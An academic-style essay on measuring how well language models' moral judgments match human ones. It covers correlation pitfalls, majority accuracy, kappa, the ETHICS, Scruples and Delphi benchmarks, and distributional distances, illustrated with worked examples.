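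Schröder and colleagues recruited 400 people in the United States, and 374 remained after an attention check. Each person rated either the originals or the reworded versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They gave the same instructions to four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and CENTAUR. CENTAUR is a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. The instructions warned that some behaviours might seem bizarre and that the odd words were not errors. Each prompt also contained a few example scenarios with ratings, and they ran each query ten times.

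On the original wording, all four models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's, at 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 0.99 for the rest. But the 30 items fall into two tight groups at opposite ends of the scale. People rated 14 as bad, averaging about −2.7, and 16 as good, averaging about 3.0. No item has a mean between −1.96, for the mildest bad act (whipping a pony that had broken loose), and 2.40, for the mildest good one (turning down a well-paid job at a weapons manufacturer).

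On Schröder and colleagues' published means, a predictor can get a very high correlation by knowing only whether people consider each act good or bad. This good/bad baseline gives every bad act one rating and every good act a higher one. The choice of ratings doesn't matter, because r stays the same when ratings are shifted or multiplied by a positive number. The baseline's correlation is 0.992, and GPT-4o-mini's, calculated from the same means, is 0.991. The result is therefore equally compatible with a model that makes fine distinctions in how wrong or admirable acts are and with one that only sorts them into good and bad.

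The baseline scores so well because the distance between the groups is large and the spread inside them is small. If the groups are the same size, with averages D apart and a standard deviation of w inside each, the baseline's correlation is

r = (D/2) / √[(D/2)² + w²]

In this set, D is about 5.7 and w is about 0.37. For items spread evenly over the scale, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.87, so 0.95 there would be clearly better than sorting into two piles. We can't tell from these 30 items how much of Dillion and colleagues' 0.95 came from sorting, because the other 434 scenarios may include more from the middle of the scale.

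### What happened after the rewording

The correlations fell sharply on the reworded items. The last row of the table shows the good/bad baseline with the labels from before the rewording.

| Predictor | r, original wording | r, reworded | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
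| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Original good/bad label | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0 |

People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average. They rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones at −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81. People rated taking a shortcut to win a marathon at −2.51 and running on the course to win it at 1.22, while GPT-4o-mini rated them at −3.80 and −3.90. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to how similar the texts are than to what they mean.

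Range restriction explains only part of the fall. The rewording pulled the human means towards the middle and cut their standard deviation from 2.94 to 1.29, so u is 0.44. With that u, the range formula predicts correlations of 0.95 for the three models that started at 0.99 and 0.87 for GPT-3.5, but the observed correlations were 0.46 to 0.64. For range restriction alone to bring 0.99 down to 0.53, the standard deviation of the human means would have had to fall to about a quarter of a point.

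Those predictions are too generous, though, because the formula assumes that a model's errors are as small in the middle of the scale as at the ends, and the original set had no items in the middle to test this. A harsher assumption is that the models could only tell good from bad. A model that read every reworded item correctly, but sorted it only by whether its new human mean was above zero, would have had a correlation of about 0.84. Sorting this coarsely on a narrower range could therefore account for a fall from 0.99 to about 0.84, but it doesn't explain the rest of the fall.

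Noise in the human ratings explains very little of the drop in correlation. People disagreed more about the reworded items, with the typical standard deviation of answers to one item rising from 1.6 to 2.2. But with nearly 190 raters per version, each item's mean rating is uncertain by only about 0.16 points, which would hardly lower the correlation.

The two GPT models scored 0.46 and 0.53, about as well as labels that ignore the rewording. GPT-4o-mini's average rating also kept its sign on all 30 items, while the average human rating changed sign on eight and became exactly zero on a ninth. Schröder and colleagues' explanation fits these two models well.

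The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1-70B and CENTAUR, which changed their ratings about half as much as people did. Schröder and colleagues also correlated each rater's ratings of the original items with its ratings of the reworded ones. The correlation was 0.54 for people, 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for CENTAUR, and after correction for multiple tests neither model differed significantly from people. But when they fitted lines predicting the reworded ratings from the original ones, for each model, separate lines for people and the model fitted significantly better than a shared line. CENTAUR's extra training on human responses made little difference to its scores. Both models scored higher than the original labels, but with only 30 items the gap between 0.52 and 0.64 could be chance.

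Some of the remaining gap may be moral disagreement. People rated trapping stray cats at −2.78 and trapping rats at 1.24, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings were −3.96 and −1.59. Changing the animal clearly affected the model's rating, and a person who objects to killing rats would also rate both cases below zero. An average rating cannot show whether a model missed the changed word or took it into account and still differed from most people.

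The reworded items are also a selected set. Schröder and colleagues wrote them so that anyone relying on the familiar wording would misjudge them, and some describe things that nobody does, such as closing the elevator door on an elderly mosquito. A score of about 0.5 on them is no better an estimate of agreement on everyday moral questions than 0.99 on the originals. The four models are no longer current, and a newer one may well distinguish "shave" from "shame". On the original 30 items, though, any model that can tell good from bad will still score about 0.99.

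### Reporting a correlation so that readers can judge it

Plotting the model's ratings against the human means is the easiest safeguard. For Schröder and colleagues' original items, the plot would show one clump of points in the bottom left corner, another in the top right, and nothing between them. A reader would see that the correlation of 0.99 comes from the distance between the clumps.

The researcher can then compute r separately for items people rated as bad and items they rated as good. For GPT-4o-mini on the original wording, r is 0.56 among the 14 bad items and −0.09 among the 16 good ones. The good/bad baseline has no correlation within either group because it gives every item in the group the same rating.

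Bland and Altman would object to splitting the scenarios this way. When a relation is clear in the whole group, they see no point in looking within categories, where r will be lower anyway. That is true of r, so each half should be compared with the value the range formula gives for it, about 0.75 for the bad acts and 0.6 for the good ones. With so few items, the observed 0.56 for the bad acts is compatible with 0.75, but chance would not easily explain a value as low as −0.09 for the good acts. Their advice also fits their patients better than these scenarios. Body mass index takes every value between low and high, so the overall relation was visible all along the range, while the 30 scenarios leave most of the scale empty.

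A separate r for contested items is harder to estimate well. Model B has r = −1 on its two contested items, but any two points with different ratings give either 1 or −1, so the figure carries little information. A useful estimate needs dozens of such items. Rating scales have no majority verdict, so researchers must also identify contested items another way, such as by a large standard deviation in the answers. Contested items tend to have means near the middle of the scale, so range restriction lowers their r as well. It is not always the only cause of a low r, since researchers who compare whole distributions of answers also find less agreement on contested dilemmas.

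The good/bad baseline needs no new data because it can be computed from the human means. In the invented data, it gives the four condemned acts 0 and the four accepted acts 1. These are the same ratings Model A gives, so its correlation on the eight items is also 0.92. Model B's 0.97 is only 0.05 higher, so its advantage is much smaller than it looks without the baseline. Any model with a correlation below 0.92 would do worse than this baseline, which uses only two ratings.

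Reporting the standard deviation of the human means lets readers compare studies. Suppose one study finds r = 0.90 on items whose means have a standard deviation of 1.3, and another finds r = 0.95 for a different model on items whose means have a standard deviation of 2.6. With u = 2, the range formula estimates that the first model would have scored 0.97 on the wider set, higher than the second model. This assumes that the first model's errors stay the same size on more extreme items, which the first study could not have tested if it included no such items.

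## Matching the majority verdict

Many researchers report majority accuracy instead of correlations. This is the share of items on which the model's verdict matches that of the human majority. The model's verdict is usually the answer it gives most often or the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

In the invented data, a model probability above 0.5 counts as "acceptable" and one below 0.5 as "unacceptable". Models A and C match the majority verdict on all eight items, so the model with the largest typical error ties for first place. Model B gives the opposite verdict on the two contested items, so it matches on six of eight, or 75%.

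The majority label doesn't record the size of the majority, so a mismatch lowers a model's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points whether ten people condemned the act or six. Suppose a fourth model gives the majority verdict on every item except 1 and 2, where it approves of kicking the dog and stealing the ring. Its majority accuracy is 75%, the same as Model B's, even though four of the ten people agree with each of Model B's two unpopular verdicts and nobody agrees with the fourth model's.

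Researchers can restore some of this information if they score each of a model's verdicts by the share of people who gave the same one. Models A and C then average 0.875, Model B 0.825 and the fourth model 0.625. No model could average more than 0.875 on these items, because people disagree with each other.

### Correcting for chance and lopsided verdicts

If the majority condemns 190 of 200 acts and accepts the other 10, a program that prints "unacceptable" every time has a majority accuracy of 95%. A model that reads the cases and matches the majority verdict on 90% of the condemned acts and 90% of the accepted ones gets 171 + 9 = 180 items right. Its majority accuracy is 90%, which ranks it below the program.

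Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches, and p_e is the share expected by chance if people and the model each kept their own proportions of verdicts but assigned them to items at random. People and Model B each accept half of the eight invented items, so p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Model B's kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, while Models A and C have a kappa of 1. The program that always prints "unacceptable" has a kappa of 0, because its 95% match rate equals p_e.

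Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. On 200 items that people condemn and accept in equal numbers, the model that gets 90% of each kind right has a kappa of 0.80. On the lopsided set, people condemn 95% of the acts and the model condemns 86%, so p_e is 0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.82. The model's agreement is about 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18 or so, which gives a kappa of 0.43. As with correlation, the score fell because the mix of cases changed.

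Balanced accuracy avoids this by computing the share of matches separately for each majority verdict and averaging the shares. It is 90% for the model on both sets and 50% for the program. On the lopsided set, though, half of the score depends on ten accepted acts, so one more mistake among them would lower the score by five points.

F1 combines precision and recall for a single verdict, such as "acceptable". Precision is the share of the model's "acceptable" verdicts that match the majority, and recall is the share of the acts the majority accepts that the model also accepts. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is its average over all the verdicts. On the lopsided set, the model accepts 28 acts but the majority accepts only nine of them, so the model's F1 for "acceptable" is 0.47 despite a recall of 90%.

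| Measure | Model, 100 condemned and 100 accepted acts | Same model, 190 condemned and 10 accepted | Always "unacceptable", 190 condemned and 10 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Readers can calculate all four measures from the number of condemned acts, the number of accepted acts, and the model's match rate for each group. Reporting these figures leaves less room for argument about which correction is right.

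### A third class for cases that divide people

With only two labels, even cases that split people get a verdict, so Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added a third in *MoCa*. They took 62 moral stories from four cognitive science papers, most of them dilemmas in which someone causes harm to prevent a greater one, and asked 25 people per story whether the act was permissible. A story counted as "yes" if more than 60% said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. They applied the same rule to the models' answer probabilities, except for chat models, which they asked to choose one of the three labels directly. Sauter and Schirmer use the same thresholds.

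GPT-4 had the highest three-class agreement on the moral stories, at 41.9%, followed by GPT-3.5-turbo at 40.3% and Claude v1 at 37.1%. But 29 of the 62 stories were ambiguous, so always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 46.8%. GPT-4's score has a margin of error of about nine points, so GPT-4 may not be worse than this baseline, but there is no evidence here that it is better.

Nie and colleagues also computed the AUC on the stories that weren't ambiguous. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" story a higher number than a randomly chosen "no" story. GPT-4 reached 0.74, where chance gives 0.5, so its answers did carry information. They avoid the word "accuracy" for the three-class score because they don't want to imply that higher agreement is necessarily better.

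The choice of cut-offs can change how the models rank. The table shows the invented models' scores under different cut-offs for the ambiguous middle class, which includes values on the boundary.

| Middle class | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cut at 0.5) | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 75% | 100% | 25% |

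With the usual band, Model B goes from last place to a perfect score. It still reverses the two contested items, but 0.4 and 0.6 now belong to the same class. Model A loses points for giving confident answers where people are split. Model C scores 100% with one band and 25% with a slightly wider one, because the wider band covers all its answers, including those on acts that everyone condemns.

Small groups of raters also make the human classes unstable. If a population is evenly split over a story, the answers of 25 people drawn from it will fall outside the ambiguous band about 23% of the time. The researcher would then mark a model wrong for correctly answering "ambiguous".

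### ETHICS, Scruples and Delphi

ETHICS, the data set that did most to make verdict matching a standard test of language models, contains almost no divided cases. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced this benchmark (a fixed set of questions with an answer key) in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Its five parts, with more than 130,000 examples in total, cover justice, virtue ethics, deontology (the ethics of duties), utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a model reads a first-person account and predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. Online workers relabelled the examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues removed those with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. For the longer stories, taken from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used, they kept only posts with at least 100 votes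 and at least 95% agreement.

The parts are scored differently. The commonsense part uses ordinary accuracy. In the utilitarian part, a model must pick the more pleasant of two situations. In the justice, deontology and virtue parts, the examples come in small groups, and a model earns credit only if it gets every example in a group right. Guessing therefore scores 50% on commonsense morality and 6.3% on justice, where each group has four claims. If a model judges 88% of single claims correctly and its errors fall at random, it will get a whole justice group right only 60% of the time.

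The best model in 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% over the five parts, against 24.2% for guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues also built a harder test by filtering out examples that models could solve from surface cues. On commonsense morality, BERT-base fell from 86.5% on the normal test to 48.7% on the harder one, which is about chance, so part of its normal score probably came from patterns in the wording. The researchers also collected about 1,000 posts that had split the forum and checked whether the models were less confident about these than about the clear ones. The three models reported had AUCs between 56% and 69%, where 50% is chance, so even when models predicted clear verdicts well, their confidence did little to separate contested cases from clear ones.

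*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) used the same forum but kept the divided cases. It contains 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 judgments, sorted into five verdicts: the author is wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or more information is needed. Each anecdote's label is the verdict with the most votes, even if it received fewer than half.

A baseline that always predicts the most common label, "other is wrong", has a macro F1 of 0.164 on the development set. Its F1 is zero on the remaining four verdicts, so its F1 on "other is wrong" must be about 0.82, which requires about 70% of the anecdotes to have that label. But only 54.4% of the individual judgments in the same set are "other is wrong". Some of the gap may come from a few anecdotes with very many votes, but turning votes into labels also tends to increase an existing imbalance between labels.

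RoBERTa had the highest macro F1 of any model on the test anecdotes, 0.305, compared with 0.490 for people. Because people's votes are split, even a perfect predictor would score well below 1. Models did much better on a simpler task, choosing the less ethical of two short actions, such as telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library or putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. On this task, RoBERTa scored 0.783 and people 0.804. Lourie and colleagues recommend using accuracy and F1 only for clear-cut tasks and comparing whole distributions for ambiguous ones.

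Training on majority labels went furthest with Delphi. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built it from an 11-billion-parameter Google model and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations, some from ETHICS. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), they wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time" on unseen examples from the bank, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3.

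Delphi's public launch soon exposed failures that this figure had not. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and a disclaimer appeared within days. Delphi also labeled it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. The test examples came from the same bank as the training examples, but visitors could type anything. On the moral stories in MoCa, Delphi's three-class agreement was 22.6%, though many of those stories divide people and Delphi had trained mostly on cases where people agree.

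In the later *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) are more careful about what the 92.8% measures. They describe it as the share of predictions that match the labels of crowdworkers, who were mainly educated, white Americans, though they still call rival models' matches "correct predictions". They acknowledge that Delphi has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They also tested newer models on the bank, where GPT-3.5 reached 79.4% and GPT-4 79.5%. GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples, which put it above GPT-4 without examples. Some of Delphi's lead may therefore come from learning how the bank labels things, which a model can do without learning anything about morality.

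Researchers still use these answer keys. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) tests models on both ETHICS and the Norm Bank. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS, warns that a high score does not guarantee that a model understands Japanese morality. Snoswell and colleagues add that newer models may have been trained on the published benchmarks, so a match could be recall.

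### Recent models on ETHICS items

New labels from new people reduce that last problem. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, picked 500 English items from ETHICS, 100 from each part, and kept those that seemed to depend on a moral consideration rather than plain facts or word matching. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, and their majority verdict became the label. Machidon and colleagues scored seven models item by item, without the 2020 grouping rule, so the justice, deontology and virtue figures below are not comparable with the earlier ones. All figures are percentages of items on which the model matched the majority verdict.

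| Model | Overall | Commonsense | Deontology | Justice | Utilitarianism | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 82.0 | 91.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 94.0 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 85.0 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 91.9 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 27B | 85.9 | 92.0 | 88.8 | 73.0 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| GaMS-27B | 80.0 | 88.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
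| GaMS3-12B-Instruct | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 12B | 78.5 | 91.0 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 50.5 | 88.0 |

The top three models differ by about three items in 500, so their order means little. With 100 items per part, a gap of a few points within a column could be chance. The models differ more on individual parts than in overall score. Gemma 12B comes last because it did no better than chance on the utilitarian part; it averages about 85% on the other four. Gemma 27B and GaMS-27B, a related model adapted to Slovene, both drop to 73% on justice.

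Pairs of annotators agreed on a verdict 88.1% of the time. Three people choosing between two verdicts can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so about 82% of the items were unanimous and about 18%, some 90 items, were decided by a single vote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed about 55 items. If most of these were 2–1 splits, it mainly disagreed with narrow majorities, but if they were unanimous, its 88.9% agreement with the majority would be a much worse result.

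The study reports a kappa of 0.857 for the best model and 0.755 for the annotators among themselves, the latter using a version of kappa for more than two raters. These figures make the model look more reliable than the people, but they should be read with caution. A kappa of 0.857 with 88.9% agreement implies a chance agreement of only 22%. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement would be at least 49% at that level of agreement, and kappa could not exceed about 0.78.

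The most likely explanation is that the model kappas pool the labels of all five parts. A pooled kappa gives a model credit for not answering "option A is better" to a question about an excuse, even though that answer wasn't available. If chance agreement were about 51%, as it was for the annotators, the best model's kappa would be 0.77, close to theirs. The comparison would still be uneven, because a majority of three people is a steadier target than one other person.

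Machidon and colleagues' main claim is that high agreement of this kind can coexist with different reasons for the same verdict.

### Whether there is a correct verdict to match

Majority accuracy treats the majority verdict as the right answer, an assumption many philosophers reject. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compare a model's verdicts with some reference answer. Only 10 assess whether a verdict is reasonable, meaning that a reasonable person could hold it. Snoswell and colleagues follow the philosopher John Rawls in arguing that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. A model that disagrees with the majority on such a problem hasn't made an error, and neither have the four people who accept the comforting lie.

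Another objection is to combining many people's judgments into one. Different ways of combining them give different answers, and nothing establishes which is right. The combined judgments can also contradict one another even if each person is consistent. Suppose three people discuss whether Ana did wrong by missing a friend's wedding. The first thinks that she promised to come and that breaking a promise is always wrong, so she did wrong. The second agrees that she promised but thinks that some promises, including this one, may be broken. The third thinks that breaking a promise is always wrong but that Ana never made one. By two votes to one, the group holds that she promised, that breaking a promise is always wrong, and that she did nothing wrong. A model with consistent views could match at most two of these three majority labels, so measuring accuracy against the majority would favor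 a model that contradicts itself.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. A crude version of the first test would accept any verdict that at least a fifth of people gave. On the invented data, Models A, B and C would then all score 100%, and the fourth model, which approves of kicking the dog, would score 75%. Model B would no longer lose points for agreeing with a minority of four in ten. But popularity is a poor measure of reasonableness, since a large group can share a prejudice, as Delphi's biases suggest.

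Defenders of majority labels can answer that the objection doesn't apply to clear cases. People's disagreement about a comforting lie is no reason to doubt that kicking a dog for amusement is wrong, and a model that approves of it has failed by any reasonable standard. Snoswell and colleagues themselves make an exception for such cases, saying that ground truth is out of reach "in general, outside of extreme cases". Hendrycks and colleagues followed the same principle in building ETHICS, discarding examples their workers disagreed about. The reply seems right, but it only supports using majority labels on clear cases, and most scores are used more broadly. High majority accuracy on clear cases shows that a model avoids verdicts nearly everyone rejects, but on contested cases it shows only how often the model agrees with the larger group.

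Which cases are clear also depends on whom the researcher asks. The writers and raters of ETHICS came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the commonsense test to annotators in India, the annotators' answers matched the answer key on 93.9% of items. Some of the remaining 6% may be mistakes, but others may be cases that people in one country agree on and people in another dispute. A researcher who wants a clear-case test for several populations therefore needs raters from each of them.

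## Comparing whole distributions of answers

A distributional distance compares the share of people who gave each answer with the share of the model's replies that gave it. It therefore includes the four in ten people who accept the comforting lie in item 4, whom majority accuracy leaves out.

### Four distances

Total variation is the simplest:

TV = ½ Σ|P(y) − Q(y)|

The total variation distance is half the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| over the possible answers, where P(y) is the share of people who gave answer y and Q(y) is the model's share. On item 4, the human shares are 0.4 for "acceptable" and 0.6 for "unacceptable", while Model A's are 0 and 1. Each share differs by 0.4, so the distance is half of 0.8, or 0.4. Four of the ten people would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match.

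With only two possible answers, the model's and people's shares differ by the same amount on each answer, so total variation equals the absolute difference in the share of "acceptable". Its average over the eight items therefore equals the mean absolute error, which is 0.125 for Model A, 0.05 for Model B and 0.225 for Model C.

Total variation ignores the order of a rating scale. Suppose the ten people rate the comforting lie on a four-point scale, and two more models match their distribution except that they never answer "very wrong". Model D moves the "very wrong" share to the next rating up, and Model E moves it to the opposite end of the scale. Total variation from the people's answers is the same for both models, even though Model D's ratings are closer to theirs.

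| | Very wrong | Slightly wrong | Mostly fine | Completely fine | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Model D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model E | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, multiplies each share that has to move by the number of scale points it moves. Model D's error is 0.2 of the answers moved by one point, and Model E's is 0.2 moved by three. The general formula for a scale with steps of one point is

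W = Σ|F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

where F_P(k) and F_Q(k) are the shares of people and of model replies at rating k or below. Researchers often divide W by its largest possible value, here 3, so that it runs from 0 to 1. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses a Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and another measure, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, for unordered ones.

A Wasserstein distance can be large because the model's average is wrong or because its answers vary too much or too little. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) therefore reports the two kinds of mismatch separately. If both distributions are bell-shaped, a variant of the distance splits neatly:

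W₂² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses the version of this formula that covers many values at once, because a model can match the human average while its answers vary far too little. For example, if people's ratings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the model's have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, W₂ is 1.5 even though the difference between the averages is 0.

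The Jensen-Shannon divergence comes from information theory. It starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂[P(y)/Q(y)], which measures how badly the shares Q predict answers that follow the shares P. The researcher averages the human and model shares into a midpoint M and compares each side with it:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

On item 4, the midpoint between people and Model A is 0.2 "acceptable" and 0.8 "unacceptable". The two KL terms are 0.151 and 0.322, and their average, JS, is 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some researchers report the square root, 0.49 here, and call it the Jensen-Shannon distance, so readers have to check which of the two a study used.

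The same gap in shares gives a larger Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence near the ends of the scale than in the middle. If 10% of people accept an act and the model never does, JS is 0.052. If 60% of people accept it and the model accepts it half the time, JS is only 0.007. Total variation is 0.1 in both cases.

Cross-entropy is the usual training measure for language models:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) log₂ Q(y)

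Cross-entropy measures how surprising the human answers would be to someone who believed the model's probabilities, so lower scores are better. On item 4, Model C scores 0.98 and Model B scores 1.09. The lowest possible score on this item is 0.97 because people disagree, which makes their answers partly unpredictable.

Model A gives "acceptable" a probability of 0 on item 4, but four people chose it, so the formula contains −0.4 × log₂ 0, which is infinite. The same happens on items 3, 5 and 6, and one infinite item is enough to make the average infinite. JS stays finite because the midpoint M always includes half of the human share. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* (Hagihara and Miyazawa, 2026) gives this as a reason for using JS.

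The standard fix is smoothing, which raises any probability below a small threshold to that threshold and lowers the probability of the opposite answer to match. The choice of threshold can determine the ranking.

| Average over the eight items | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference in shares | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.225 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.072 | 0.007 | 0.101 |
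| Cross-entropy, no smoothing | infinite | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Cross-entropy, threshold 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Cross-entropy, threshold 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

A perfect model would have a cross-entropy of 0.36 on these items. Model A ranks second with a threshold of 0.05 and last with a threshold of 0.01, although its answers are the same. Zeros are also common when researchers estimate a model's probabilities by counting its replies. If a model calls an act acceptable 2% of the time, there is about a 50% chance that none of 32 replies will call it acceptable. An infinite score may therefore only mean that the researcher collected too few replies.

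Cross-entropy does show when a model never gives an answer that some people give, which the other distances can miss. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this field, warns that a model can have a small total variation or JS while giving no probability to a rare but credible answer. On item 3, the roommate's diary, Model A has a total variation of only 0.1, yet it never gives the answer that one person in ten gave. The survey suggests reporting an overall distance and a separate check for missing answers. This avoids choosing a smoothing threshold.

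### The gap on 1,618 Reddit dilemmas

Russo and colleagues used the absolute difference in shares in the largest test of this kind on everyday moral conflicts. For each of ten models, they compared the forum's verdicts on each dilemma with an equal number of the model's replies, 32 on average.

Russo and colleagues started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one as a neutral retelling. They did this because models are trained on a great deal of Reddit and might have memorized a post's verdict, and because models tend to side with the narrator. On the original posts, the models' answers were close to the commenters' when more than 90% of commenters supported the narrator (a KL divergence of 0.12) but much further away when more than 90% opposed the narrator (above 0.35). After the rewriting, the divergences were 0.12 and 0.14. The researchers then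 asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each retelling still resembled a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged.

The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models (GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) and 0.28 for the Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 3). Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Qwen 1.5-72B and DBRX Instruct had larger gaps, between 0.31 and 0.34. A panel that pooled replies from all the models had the smallest gap, 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender didn't bring its gap below that of the GPT models.

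The models' answers were close to people's when at least 90% of commenters agreed. Near an even split, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high, and point out that people probably need advice most in the divided cases.

Two simple baselines help to interpret these figures. The first always gives the majority verdict, so its gap on a dilemma is 1 minus the consensus. The second splits its replies evenly on every dilemma, so its gap is the consensus minus 0.5. Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into five consensus bands of nearly equal size. If the consensus in each band averages the middle of the band, the overall average is 0.75, and both baselines have an average gap of 0.25. The GPT models therefore did no better on average than random answers would.

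The random program does badly on clear dilemmas and well on divided ones, whereas the majority predictor's gap rises from 0.05 on the clearest dilemmas to 0.45 on the most divided. The models' gaps also rise as people become more divided. A model that gives the same verdict nearly every time must have a large gap when people are evenly split, whichever side it takes. The rise therefore mostly shows that the models answer consistently, and doesn't show that they misjudge which way people lean.

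The temperature setting also changed the gap. At temperature 0, which removes nearly all chance from the replies, the gap was 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. At temperature 1, it fell to 0.25 and 0.29. A model that gave the majority's verdict every time would have a gap of 0.25, so at temperature 0 both models must have sided with the minority on many dilemmas.

The human data also has weaknesses. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's commenters are online, outspoken and comfortable sharing personal experiences in public, and that an English-language forum probably reflects Western norms. The commenters also judged the original posts, while the models judged the retellings. In a check with 100 participants, readers of the two versions agreed 86% to 92% of the time on facts such as who the narrator was and what the dispute was about. Nobody compared the readers'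 moral verdicts, so a detail that mattered to commenters may be missing from the text the models received.

Even the overall balance of the human verdicts is uncertain. The 2025 preprint reports that 63% of judgments were "acceptable" and 27% "unacceptable", but the version published in 2026 reverses these figures. The preprint also reports that models usually defaulted to "acceptable" on the divided dilemmas, so it is unclear whether they defaulted to the verdict that people gave more often overall.

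### How much of a gap is chance

Even a perfect model would not have a gap of 0. Suppose that people in general accept an act with probability p and that a model does too. The researcher sees only n human judgments and n replies, and two samples from the same source rarely have the same share. The expected gap is approximately

0.8 × √[2p(1 − p)/n]

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two shares, and multiplying by 0.8 converts it into an average absolute difference. With 32 judgments and 32 replies, the result is 0.8 × √(0.5/32) = 0.10 at an even split and about 0.04 at 95% consensus. These values are the noise floor, the average gap that sampling alone would produce if the model's distribution matched people's exactly.

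| Consensus | Noise floor | Always the majority verdict | Replies always split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gaps of 0.30 and 0.34 near an even split are about three times the noise floor, so chance can't explain them. Subtracting the floor to get a "true" gap of 0.20 or 0.24 would be a mistake. Chance inflates small gaps because an absolute difference can't be negative, but it raises a large gap about as often as it lowers it, so a true gap of 0.30 would still come out at about 0.30 on average.

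On the clearest dilemmas, a predictor that always gives the majority's answer has a gap of 0.05 and a perfect model has a gap of about 0.04, so the two are hard to distinguish with 32 judgments per dilemma. Russo and colleagues' finding that models match people when consensus is high could therefore hold even if the models never reproduce the minority's answer.

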